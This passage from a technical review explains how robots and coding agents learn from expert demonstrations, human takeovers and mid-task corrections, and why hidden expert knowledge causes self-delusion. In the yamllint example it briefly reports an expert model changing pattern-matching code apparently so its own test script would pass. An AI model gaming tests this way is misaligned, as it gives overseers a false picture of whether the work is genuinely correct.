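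Three short runs are only an illustration, and Ortega and colleagues used exact probabilities instead of a trained network. Swamy and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation for 2,000 steps with many settings. Where the deluded version failed, it repeated its first arm indefinitely and so was right in only a fifth of episodes. Small changes in the settings could determine whether it failed. The table suggests why. If the feedback were right 90 percent of the time instead of 75, a loss would divide the odds by nine, outweighing the factor of six from the model's own choice.

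Trained networks make the same mistake. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, cloned the slot-machine expert with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps. Its choices closely matched those of the deluded calculation. The team also tested three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. On all three, the cloned policies did much worse than policies trained with access to the hidden fact. Training used a constant supply of new expert runs, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the failure.

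### Why the expert has to know something hidden

Self-delusion arises only if the expert acts on information the model lacks. If the boxes were transparent, the model would know θ before it chose, so its choice could not change its estimate of θ. Conditioning on the action would then give the same answer as treating it as a causal intervention.

The mistake also fades if later observations reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. A car trained on their records might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. If the tyres immediately slip by a noticeable amount, the car can correct that inference. If the signs are faint or come late, it will give more weight to its own speed. Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be large when the expert is consistent and the environment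 is noisy, and also when the hidden fact always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what happens next.

Language models could make this mistake too. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the model's training text, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was, so the model may then treat its guess as fact.

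*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a condition that rules out the problem. Records are "compliant" if each action depends only on the visible history, not also on the hidden task. Past actions then carry no extra evidence about the task, so it doesn't matter who took them. A human operator breaks this condition by acting on something the robot's camera can't see.

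As Ortega and colleagues note, a better model or more demonstrations can't cure self-delusion while the fact stays hidden.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies corrections. In the two-box game, a round of training would go like this:

1. The model gives a probability for each box that the expert might open, then picks a box according to those probabilities.
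2. The expert reveals which box they would have opened. The loss is −log *P*(expert's box), so the model pays for giving the expert's choice a low probability, whichever box it picked itself. This signal is counterfactual because nobody acts on the expert's choice.
3. The model's own choice enters the history, and the model predicts what is in that box. The loss is −log *P*(actual contents). This signal is factual because it comes from what happened.

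The model finds a frog in half of these games, so it gets the lowest average loss by predicting a prize with probability 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is flexible enough and training reaches the lowest loss, the model makes predictions that treat its own past actions as causal interventions.

They did not train a network this way. The best experimental support comes from DAgger, which collects expert labels similarly. In Vuorio and colleagues' three control tasks, DAgger quickly approached the performance of a policy trained with access to the hidden fact.

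Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 2, but the model picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and the trainer can't switch to a recording that starts with box 1, because the prize was in a different place in that game. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

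Vuorio and colleagues reduced the need for an expert by letting the learner explore. A network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, without using the choice of action as a clue. It then estimates the hidden fact in each expert recording, and the policy learns to imitate the expert given that estimate. The method matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the other. It requires an environment the learner can explore, and it assumes the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, which wouldn't hold for a car driving over patches of ice.

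Douglas and colleagues used an expert only in the first round of training. They trained a small transformer on games in which an expert opens a padlock with a 15-bit code. Ten bits were always the same, while the other five changed and only the expert knew them. The researchers then let the model play, marked its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results. The model got better at predicting whether the lock would open, and a measure of the gap between the predicted and actual chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But without an expert's answers it learned little about which switches to flip, and its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

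### When human and machine actions alternate

A takeover record contains actions by both the human and the machine, but only the human's past actions are evidence about what the human knew. Ortega and colleagues derive this rule for a text in which a person writes the first and third words and a language model writes the second. Only the first and third words count as evidence about the person's knowledge and intentions.

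The same reasoning extends to a record of any length:

*P*(θ | history) ∝ *P*(θ) × ∏<sub>all steps</sub> *P*(observation | θ, past) × ∏<sub>human steps</sub> *P*(human action | θ, past)

Observations count at every step, but actions count only where the control label shows a human was in charge. Ortega and colleagues did not test their rule for mixed text, and applying it to robot takeovers is an inference from their result.

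In the two-box game, suppose the records contain 1,000 games in which the expert opened the box and 1,000 in which the model picked at random:

| Records | Prizes | Predicted chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| labelled "expert" | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 |
| labelled "model" | 500 of 1,000 | ½ |
| no labels | 1,500 of 2,000 | ¾ |

Without labels, the prediction is wrong for both groups.

The label can also improve decisions. Suppose that either the expert or the model has already chosen a box, and the model has to finish the game. A prize earns 1 point and a frog loses 1 point. The model can open the chosen box at once, or give up 0.3 points to look inside first and then open the right one. With labels, it should open the box at once when the expert chose, earning 1 point, and look first when it made the choice itself, earning 0.7. If both cases are equally common, it averages 0.85 points. Without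 labels, opening the box at once earns 0.5 on average, so the best the model can do is look every time and earn 0.7.

The mug episode could involve a similar choice. Suppose the operator can see the handle but the robot's camera can't. If the operator moved the gripper to the left of the mug, the handle is probably on the left, but if the policy moved it there, the gripper's position is no evidence of where the handle is.

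Wang, Shi and Qi (2022), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, prove that a policy that receives another agent's intended action as input, and can choose differently, does at least as well as both that agent and the best policy without this input. In their example, the best decision depends on one visible fact and one hidden fact, and the human's choice follows the hidden one. The human alone earns 0.6 on average and the best policy without the human's choice earns 0.4, but a policy that uses the human's choice earns 1.0. For longer tasks, their method keeps the other agent's past actions separate from its own, as a control label would. The method needs a recommendation at every step, but a takeover log contains the human's choices only during takeovers.

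Ortega and colleagues suggest treating an action and its intervened version as different symbols, which amounts to attaching a control label. The drawback is that labels increase the number of possible histories, and training has to cover the ones that matter. Three yes-or-no actions can form 8 histories without labels and 64 with them.

It also has to teach the model what the labels mean. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Gemma 3 12B questions with two possible answers, then gave it a chance to change its mind. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. When the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model, the rates were 33.2 percent with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with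 it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. So the label affected the model's behaviour in the wrong direction, because the model gave extra weight to its own answer, which contained no new information, and apparently ignored the other model's answer, which might have contained some. The experiment did not involve human takeovers or training with labels.

Language models can also do worse after seeing their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that hiding older turns improved performance on a long task that didn't require those turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. This is at most a related problem, because no expert with hidden knowledge is involved.

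### When the supervisor chooses the moment

The rule for mixed histories assumes that the timing of takeovers doesn't depend on the hidden fact, but in practice it often does. Suppose the model reaches for a box at random, and the expert takes over whenever it reaches for the wrong one. Every box the model opens then contains a prize. Even with perfect control labels, the records imply that the model's own choices find a prize 100 percent of the time, but the true figure falls to 50 percent when the expert leaves. If the expert catches only 80 percent of the wrong choices, the records imply 83 percent.

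The takeovers are also misleading, because the right move in each one is to switch to the other box. A policy trained only on takeovers could learn to switch every time it reaches for a box, and never open either. DAgger avoids this by asking the expert about every reach, including the correct ones, so the expert says to switch only half the time.

A log therefore needs to record whether anyone was ready to step in, as well as who was in control.

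## A box-folding robot trained on whole rollouts

HG-DAgger trains only on the human's corrections. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, in contrast, describes a robot that learned to fold cardboard boxes from whole rollouts, complete attempts that include the robot's own steps. The project, ABC, also released 3,500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

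### Two rounds of corrections

The ABC team started with a policy pretrained on those recordings, which cover 195 tasks, but it could not fold a box at all. Operators tend to fold boxes in different ways, which makes their demonstrations hard to imitate, so the team collected another 10 hours of demonstrations under stricter instructions and trained on those. The resulting policy scored 24 percent. The team graded box folding out of five points, for picking up the box, folding each side, closing the lid and tucking in the flaps. If 24 percent is average progress on this scale, the robot usually picked up the box and got little further.

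The policy made roughly the right movements but failed at the small adjustments between them. The team therefore ran it under supervision, and an operator took over whenever it struggled. Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings. The operator was in control for about 30 percent of the first round and 15 percent of the second. After each round, the team trained the latest policy for another 75,000 steps on a mix drawn 80 percent from earlier data, 10 percent from the new interventions and 10 percent from the rest of the new episodes.

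Within the new data, this is the same equal split that IWR uses. The human-controlled part is smaller, so each of its steps counts about 2.3 times as much as a robot step in the first round and 5.7 times in the second.

A chart in the paper shows average progress before and after the corrections, but the text gives no score for either round. The paper calls the intervention data crucial for good performance. Part of the gain may come from the longer training, since the 24 percent policy never received the additional steps.

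### The missing cage

In the earlier recordings, white walls enclosed the robot on three sides. The team removed the walls before collecting the interventions. If the earlier data was combined with only the interventions, the background therefore indicated whether to fold normally or make a correction. According to the paper, a policy trained on this combination relied on that difference and got worse. This is causal confusion, and the missing walls correspond to the brake light.

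A simplified example shows why the robot's own steps help. Suppose that the caged recordings contain no corrections, that a correction is right whenever a flap is crooked, and that the network can recognise a crooked flap nine times out of ten. Outside the cage, it can either look at the flap or ignore it and always make the more common movement:

| New data in the mix | Share that are corrections | Accuracy if it ignores the flap | Accuracy if it looks |
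|---|---|---|---|
| interventions only | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| interventions and robot steps, equal weight | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| whole first round, every step equal | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| whole second round, every step equal | 15% | 85% | 90% |

With interventions only, the most accurate rule outside the cage is to correct every time, so the robot would pull at flaps that are already straight. When the mix also includes the robot's steps, the same background appears with both ordinary folding and corrections, so the network has to use the flap to tell them apart. Ignoring the flap reduces accuracy most when the weights are equal. In the last row, a slightly weaker network would do better by never correcting anything.

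Some of the cue remains, because corrections still make up half of the examples outside the cage and none of those inside. Recording everything in the same surroundings would remove it. The change of background probably wasn't harmful by itself, since many of the project's policies trained only on data from inside the cage also work outside it.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The paper says that the 80:10:10 mix worked better than whole episodes or interventions alone, but it doesn't give scores for the alternatives. It also says that the cage accounts for only part of the difference, and it describes no experiment that changed only the walls. The mix also keeps the robot's struggles just before each takeover, which Sirius would have dropped, so the policy learns to copy those too.

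The handover back to the robot created another possible shortcut. The policy receives the last few executed actions as an input, and right after a takeover, those actions are the operator's. They can help when the camera image doesn't show whether to retry a flap or move on. But the policy can also just continue the previous movement. In one example, the robot missed a bottle and carried on to the bin with an empty gripper. On a shirt-folding task, the ABC team shortened this input from four actions to one, and the robot completed 8 of 10 trials instead of 5. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the copycat problem.

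### Cutting out the failure

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared whole recordings with corrections alone as training data. For each of four tasks, a two-armed robot had 200 successful demonstrations and 50 recordings of a failure followed by a recovery. The table shows the results for folding a towel. In the disturbed trials, a person moved the towel, got in the robot's way or forced its grip to slip.

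| Training data | Labels for good and bad actions | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations only | no | 40% | 20% |
| demonstrations and whole failure-recovery episodes | no | 0% | not tested |
| demonstrations and corrections only | no | 40% | 20% |
| all data, with four times the recovery data | no | 20% | 20% |
| same as above | yes | 70% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 10 trials, and the person running them didn't know which policy was in use. The drop from 40 percent to zero could be due to chance. The effect of the labels is more convincing, because across both conditions the policy trained with labels succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for the policy trained on the same data without them.

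Liufu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the whole episode learns to treat the mistake as the trigger for the correction. They therefore cut off the failure and store the correction as a separate episode. But their policy takes only the current observation as input, so it can't detect a mistake that happened earlier. A simpler explanation is that whole episodes contain bad actions, which the policy learns to copy through cloning.

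The cut may also help because these models output a chunk of actions at a time, often 50. In the mug log, a chunk that starts at step 80 contains 11 steps of drift followed by 39 steps of the operator's correction. Training on that chunk teaches the policy to respond to the image at step 80 by drifting first and then fixing the problem. Ending the episode at the takeover prevents this.

Corrections alone didn't improve towel folding, but they seem to have helped with pouring water, where success in disturbed trials rose from 20 to 60 percent. Averaged over all four tasks, it rose from 20 to 37.5 percent.

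To use the failures as well, Liufu and colleagues give every step a label between 0 and 1. Demonstrations and corrections get 1, and the movements that lead into a failure get 0. In attempts that never recover, the label is

*v*<sub>*t*</sub> = *V* (1 − *t*/*T*)³

where *V* estimates how closely the attempt resembles a successful one, and *T* is its length. If *V* is 0.8, the label starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.1 halfway through. The robot can then learn from a good approach without copying how the attempt ended. The policy receives the label as an input, and when it runs on its own, the input is always 1.

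To check whether the finished towel policy used the label, the researchers set it to 0, which made the policy imitate low-value actions. Success fell from 22 of 30 trials to 14. The label therefore probably matters, but the policy still folded the towel in almost half of the trials.

The method needed a lot of recovery data. With the original 50 episodes per task, the labelled policy succeeded in an average of 30 percent of disturbed trials, compared with 37.5 percent for the policy trained on corrections alone. The towel comparison also lacks a policy trained on four times as many corrections without the failures, so some of the labelled policy's advantage over corrections alone may come from the additional corrections.

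These results don't necessarily conflict with the box-folding study. During box folding, the operator let the robot act on its own 70 to 85 percent of the time, so many of the robot's steps were probably fine. In the towel recordings, operators deliberately steered the robot into failures, so including the rest of the episode added a much larger share of bad actions. A control label wouldn't have distinguished the failures from the corrections, because a human produced both.

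### Good and bad actions in one policy

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used to train robots for laundry and espresso, also keeps the whole episode and labels its actions. It starts from the value function *V* introduced with the mug log, in which each remaining step costs one point, and calculates the advantage of a stretch of steps:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + *V*(end) − *V*(start)

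Ten steps have a positive advantage only if they bring success more than ten steps closer. Suppose that the threshold for a good action is 0 and that the value function gives these estimates for four ten-step stretches:

| Stretch | Value at start | Value at end | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot approaches the mug | −175 | −160 | +5 | good |
| robot drifts wide | −110 | −140 | −40 | bad |
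| operator hesitates | −140 | −140 | −10 | good, because a human acted |
| operator grasps the handle | −140 | −80 | +50 | good |

These labels couldn't come from a single successful log. The recorded value in such a log rises by exactly ten over any ten steps, so every advantage would be zero. The value function has to learn from other episodes, including failures, that a gripper beside the handle is in a bad position.

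The policy then trains on every step, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its instructions. In deployment, the instructions always contain the positive version. Suppose that in similar situations the robot drifted wide 60 percent of the time and steered toward the handle 40 percent of the time. If 10 percent of the drifts and 90 percent of the correct movements have a positive label, the chance of steering correctly is

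0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86 percent

Plain cloning would steer correctly 40 percent of the time.

Throwing data away can hurt in practice, even though a policy trained only on the steps with positive labels would in theory learn the same thing. The ABC team found this when it labelled shirt-folding recordings by operator. A policy trained only on one skilled operator's recordings folded 2 of 10 shirts, though it also had less training because it started to overfit. A policy trained on everyone's recordings without labels folded 4. With labels, the policy folded 8 when the prompt named the skilled operator and 5 when it named a less skilled one.

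The exact form of the label seems to matter less. Liufu and colleagues compared their method with a version of RECAP that used the same amount of recovery data, and each method succeeded in 27 of 40 trials across water pouring and towel folding.

RECAP labels all human corrections as good, whatever their calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues say they found this useful, and that it is reasonable if human experts always correct well. They also say that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts can't keep the quality of their corrections consistent. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot actions it wouldn't find on its own, while the robot can learn subtler things, such as speed, from its own attempts.

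### Learning from the replaced segment

*Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a way to get labels without a value function. When the robot is close to failing, the operator pauses it, moves it back to an earlier position and shows a better continuation from there. The recording then contains two continuations from the same point, with the human's labeled good and the robot's labeled bad.

The policy learns to predict both kinds of action. During deployment, the system computes a good and a bad prediction and combines them:

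action = bad + 1.25 × (good − bad)

If the bad prediction moves the gripper 4 mm left and the good one moves it 4 mm right, the robot moves it 6 mm right, which is further from the mistake than the human's correction. This can help when the two predictions differ because of the mistake, but it also exaggerates any difference in style between the human and the robot.

The researchers tested this method on plugging in an Ethernet cable and compared it with HG-DAgger and their own version of RECAP. All three methods used the same 200 demonstrations and 450 correction episodes. Each method's policies collected a third of the corrections, so the data didn't favour any method. No training chunk spanned a switch from robot to human control.

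Their version of RECAP always labelled human-controlled chunks as good. It labelled robot-controlled chunks as good only if their advantage was in the top 30 percent, and left the rest unlabelled. The researchers left failed attempts out of policy training because that gave better results. This goes against the idea that a policy benefits from seeing bad actions with a label, at least when the label comes from an estimated value.

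| Method | Success in 30 trials | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP version | 60% | 0.67 |
| paired good and bad segments | 70% | 0.90 |

HG-DAgger did worse than the paired method after every round. The two methods in the table differ by only three successful trials, but their failed trials got to different stages. Each trial earns a third of a point each for grasping the cable, passing it to the other arm and inserting it. With the paired method, the failed trials averaged two of the three stages, so the robot failed only at the final insertion. With RECAP, they averaged about half a stage, so the robot usually failed to grasp the cable.

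Both methods treat every human correction as good, so this experiment doesn't test that assumption. It mainly suggests that direct comparisons from the same starting point can be more reliable than an estimated value.

Rewinding also helps with reaction time, because the operator picks the point where the mistake began. If the scene can't be restored, the operator has to correct the robot from where it is, and the system gets a good example without a matching bad one.

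### What the current policy would do next

*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of RECAP's value function, which learns from the outcomes of recordings that mix old policies, the current policy and human operators. A human rescue can therefore make the value too high for the robot acting alone, as at step 90 of the mug log.

ALOE estimates the value of a specific chunk of actions in a specific state. For a chunk of *h* actions, the training target is

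rewards during the chunk + γ<sup>*h*</sup> × *Q*(next state, next chunk)

where γ is the discount factor and *Q* is the value function. The next chunk comes from the current policy, even if the recording shows a human in control at that point. In the mug log, the value of the drift then depends on whether the robot itself could recover from step 90. The operator's quick grasp no longer makes the drift look good.

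This creates a problem because the recordings may not show what happens when the current policy continues. Where they don't, the value function has to extrapolate, and its estimates tend to be too high. ALOE therefore trains two estimates and uses the lower one. On objects it had never seen, the robot succeeded 70 percent of the time with the lower estimate and 45 percent with the average of the two.

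The policy learns by weighted cloning, which gives actions more weight if their estimated value is higher than the current policy's average in the same state. Human actions are weighted by the same rule, so if the operator hesitates where the policy would act well, the hesitation should get a low weight.

Yang and colleagues tested ALOE on four tasks, with 60 trials per method on each. The table compares it with cloning of successful data, with a similar weighting method based on recorded returns, and with their own version of RECAP, which they ran on only one task:

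| Task | Cloning | Recorded returns | RECAP version | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| packing a phone | 43% | 65% | not tested | 80% |
| folding laundry | 43% | 52% | not tested | 59% |
| sorting products | 82% | 80% | not tested | 87% |
| assembling a phone set | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

The lead on the assembly task is unlikely to be chance, but the differences in sorting are small enough to be noise. In tests with the current policy, ALOE's estimates also matched the actual returns more closely, with a correlation of 0.96, compared to 0.76 for the method based on recorded returns. In one recording, that method assigned a high advantage to an empty grasp, while ALOE didn't.

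It is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling human rescues better. When the robot makes a mistake that requires a takeover, the procedure ends the attempt there and records a failure. This already separates the human's success from the robot's mistake, which could also help the methods based on recorded returns. ALOE's advantage may come mostly from evaluating individual actions. In laundry folding, success fell from 59 to 50 percent when the value function no longer took the action as input, and to 45 percent when it was also trained on recorded returns, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

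On the assembly task, the share of human-controlled frames fell from 81 to 6 percent during training. A rule that labels every human action as good would therefore label most of the early data as good, regardless of its quality, and leave the policy few examples labeled bad for contrast. This may have hurt the RECAP version, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

### When the human's actions are not good

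The methods in this section treat the parts of the mug log differently:

| Method | Robot's approach | Robot's drift | Operator's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC mix | copies it | copies it | copies it with extra weight |
| RECAP | labels it by advantage | labels it by advantage | always labels it good |
| *Meituan-Robotics-0*, paired method | leaves it out | labels it bad | always labels it good |
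| ALOE | weights it by advantage | weights it by advantage | weights it by advantage |

Only ALOE lets the data show that a correction was poor. How much this matters depends on how well people can control the robot. With a simple arm and gripper, a practised operator can often take over smoothly. A humanoid is much harder to control because the operator has to match its whole body and both hands with little or no sense of touch.

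*ROVE* provides the clearest evidence against the assumption. It found that even skilled operators hesitated after taking over a humanoid, pulled the hand back or needed time to adjust to the robot's position. An HG-DAgger policy trained on these interventions often hesitated too, and it did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations on both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster.

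Their remedy divides each intervention into an adaptation phase and a recovery phase. The reward includes a 500-point penalty at the end of the adaptation phase, so the value function learns to assign low values to both the robot's failure and the operator's hesitation. The penalty doesn't lower the value of the recovery, because the recovery comes after it. Someone has to mark where the adaptation phase ends.

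The value function also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose a situation leads equally often to returns of −100 and −500. The ordinary average is −300, but if outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as outcomes below it, the estimate becomes −140. The higher estimate makes sense if the bad outcomes came from clumsy operation, which the robot could learn to avoid, but it is misleading if they came from bad luck.

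Over three rounds, success rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 percent on the toaster task. Each round added data, so the remedy doesn't account for the whole increase. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP, but the methods differ in both how they estimate values and how they label human actions.

A correction can also be useful early in training but too poor to copy later. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 human-controlled steps with what their final policy would have done in the same states. The policy's actions differed from the human's, and their estimated value was at least as high. The researchers suggest that people who can't see the robot's full policy may correct it with a different strategy.

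Under RECAP, a correction that helped a weak policy in the first round keeps its positive label several rounds later, when the policy may have found a better way to do the task. This is a reason to judge corrections against the current policy, as ALOE does.

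## Software agents that hand over to an expert partway

In the robot studies, the person who takes over may react late, hesitate or prefer another grasp. If a stronger model takes over instead, those complications disappear and only the mixture of two policies remains. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with agents that fix software bugs. A small language model (the student) starts the task, and a stronger one (the expert) takes over partway and finishes it.

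In each turn, a software agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test, and then receives the output. Its next turn depends on the whole transcript so far, so a mistake stays in the model's input even after the agent has undone its effect on the code.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a switch point at random between turns 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work until then.
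3. Rewrite the transcript in the expert's format and let the expert finish. The expert receives no notice that another model wrote the first part.
4. Run the project's unit tests, which check whether the code behaves correctly. Discard every run that fails any of them, and every run that the student submitted before the switch.
5. Train the student on the expert's turns only.

If *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the transcript before turn *t* and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the agent wrote in that turn, training maximises

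Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *m*<sub>*t*</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*A*<sub>*t*</sub> | *H*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 for the expert's turns and 0 for the student's. This exclusion is called masking. The student's turns are never targets, but they remain in *H*<sub>*t*</sub>, so the model still reads them.

With DAgger, the expert would instead provide one action at every student turn, and the unit tests can't be used to evaluate a single action. Random switching also avoids a problem with human takeovers, because the timing of the switch doesn't depend on whether the student has made a mistake.

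### How far the student drifts

To measure covariate shift, Lauffer and colleagues ran two students and their expert 50 times each on 10 tasks. Both students had learned by cloning the expert. At each turn, a text-embedding model converted the transcript so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They fitted a normal distribution to each model's lists and calculated the distance between each student's distribution and the expert's.

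The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The expert's own runs stayed close to one another. Lauffer notes in a shorter account, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, that students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters drifted about equally.

This measure doesn't distinguish a mistake from a different but equally good approach. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct one, the divergence between the student's and the expert's next-word probabilities on the student's own transcripts. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 when the student trained only on full expert runs, then climbed back to about 0.126 as training continued. It stayed near 0.10 when the student trained on runs that mixed student and expert turns.

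### What the corrections added

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, so the scores below are useful only for comparing training conditions. The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert:

| Further training data | Issues resolved |
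|---|---|
| none | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| corrections and expert runs, without masking | 31.8% |
| corrections and expert runs, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

When trained on about 3,000 runs, the student resolved 20 more issues if corrections replaced a third of the expert runs. That difference could be chance, but the mix with corrections also did better at about 2,000 runs. Training on full student runs made this student much worse, even though all of those runs had passed the tests.

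The 7-billion-parameter student had a weaker expert, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Training on corrections raised the student's score on the smaller SWE-bench Lite from 13.3 to 17 percent, while training on full student runs helped little, if at all. On SWE-bench Verified, corrections beat full expert runs by a relative 14 percent for this student and 13 percent for the larger one.

Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that the student learns more from later switches. With training sets of equal size, switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31, 32.4 and 32.6 percent. The largest gap is only eight issues, so the evidence is weak.

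### One shared run

One published run concerns yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Users can tell it to skip certain files, but the setting fails if they write the file patterns as a list instead of a single block of text. The student worked for about 30 turns before Claude took over:

| Turns | In control | What happens | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | student | lists the files and searches for "ignore" | no |
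| 4–30 | student | views files 27 times in a row, usually 50 lines at a time | no |
| 31–32 | expert | views the last two pieces of `config.py` | yes |
| 33–36 | expert | reproduces the error and edits the faulty code | yes |
| 37–62 | expert | tests the fix, makes further changes and runs the project's tests | yes |

The student found the right file in its second turn and read it in full. It later reread the whole file in pieces, and it was partway through a third reading when the expert took over. Masking reduces the share of training targets in this run that are commands to view a file from about half to about a sixth.

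Masking also removes the student's useful search in turn 2 and leaves in two of the unnecessary views. Those views are the expert's first two turns, which continue the student's third reading of the file. In the second, the expert asks for lines 200 to 238, and the file's length appears only in the transcript. Because the expert continued the unnecessary reading, the student trains on the end of its own bad habit.

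The rest of the expert's part isn't all good either. After fixing the original fault, the expert changed how yamllint matches patterns to file names, apparently to make its own test script pass. The project's tests still passed, so these edits became training targets too.

The student's mistakes that remain in the context can be useful, because the student will make the same kinds of mistakes when it works alone and needs to learn what to do after them. This differs from robot data, where cues such as an operator's hand or a missing cage are gone once the robot works alone. However, only turn 31 follows a transcript that the student wrote entirely by itself. By turn 50, the model is learning to continue 19 turns of expert work, which won't be in its context when it works alone. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) limits this by keeping only a short expert continuation, which is three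 actions long in its published example.

Other projects time the switch differently. *OpenMobile* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, switches when a monitor detects that the learner has strayed. This yields more examples of recovery, but it brings back the timing problem that random switching avoids, because every handover follows an apparent error. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), the expert takes over once the student has a complete solution, right or wrong, and checks it. Lauffer and colleagues have no corrections for this situation, because they discard runs that the student submits before the switch.

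Masking can also depend on whether a step produced an error instead of who took it. *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps steps that produced an error message in the context but excludes them from the loss, which improved its model by over two points. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to work with satellite data, the same kind of masking lowered a measure of invalid actions by 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points at two model sizes. In the yamllint run, this rule would have masked only the two views that requested lines past the end of a file, because the other 25 produced no error.

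### Why passing the tests wasn't enough

The tests check only the final code, so on an easy enough task an agent can keep rereading the same files and still solve it. Such a run contains dozens of nearly identical actions, which all push the model in the same direction during training.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed every run that contained either of two patterns:

- the same action, with the same details, three times in a row
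- a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row

In the 7-billion-parameter setting, the filter removed 260 runs, or 8.5 percent, most of them for repeated file reading. In the 32-billion-parameter setting, it removed 45, or 3.6 percent. Removing these few runs had a large effect, because without the filter the smaller student scored 11 percent on SWE-bench Lite, below its starting score of 13.3 percent.

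The published filtering rule should also have excluded the yamllint run, which has 29 consecutive file views across the student's and expert's turns. Lauffer and colleagues present the run as an example from their training data, so it may come from before filtering, or the filter may count views differently.

It is also unclear how the filter raised the score, since it did not visibly prevent loops. GPT-5 sorted the larger student's failed runs by cause. Among those with no submitted solution, it blamed loops for 53.7 percent with the filter and 51.2 percent without it. More runs also ended without a submission when the filter was used.

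The test filter creates a further problem when the student's turns are training targets, because those turns can pass the filter on the strength of the expert's work. On the 32-billion-parameter student's training tasks, the student alone solved 36 percent of attempts, while the student and expert together solved 62.3 percent. If the tasks were comparable, the student alone would have failed in at least 42 percent of the attempts that succeeded jointly.

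This matters because selection is what gives training on one's own actions a direction. If a model trains on everything it does, the first updates cancel out on average, since

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) = 0

Training only on successful runs favours whatever the student did in them, including mistakes that the expert repaired. That could explain part of the fall from 40 to 31.8 percent without masking, but not all of it, because training on full student runs also hurt the larger student, and no expert had rescued those runs. The smaller student scored 17 percent with or without masking, and the experiments don't explain why.

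### Letting the expert score the student's actions

On-policy distillation also uses an expert, but it trains on everything the student writes. The student works alone to the end, and the expert scores each token, a word or part of a word. The score is

log π<sub>expert</sub>(token | transcript) − log π<sub>student</sub>(token | transcript)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6. If the expert gives it 0.03, the score is −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the expert gives it 0.9, the score is +0.4. A bad action can therefore stay in the loss, because a negative score can make it less likely. However, the method needs the expert's probabilities for the student's tokens. As Lauffer points out, most commercial models don't provide these, whereas corrections need only the expert's output.

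The expert's scores also depend on the student's earlier mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The expert gave low scores to the phrases that led to the mistake, but not to the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it. This is reasonable as long as the expert catches the mistake where it begins.

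Several experiments from 2026 show how easily an expert follows a flawed text instead:

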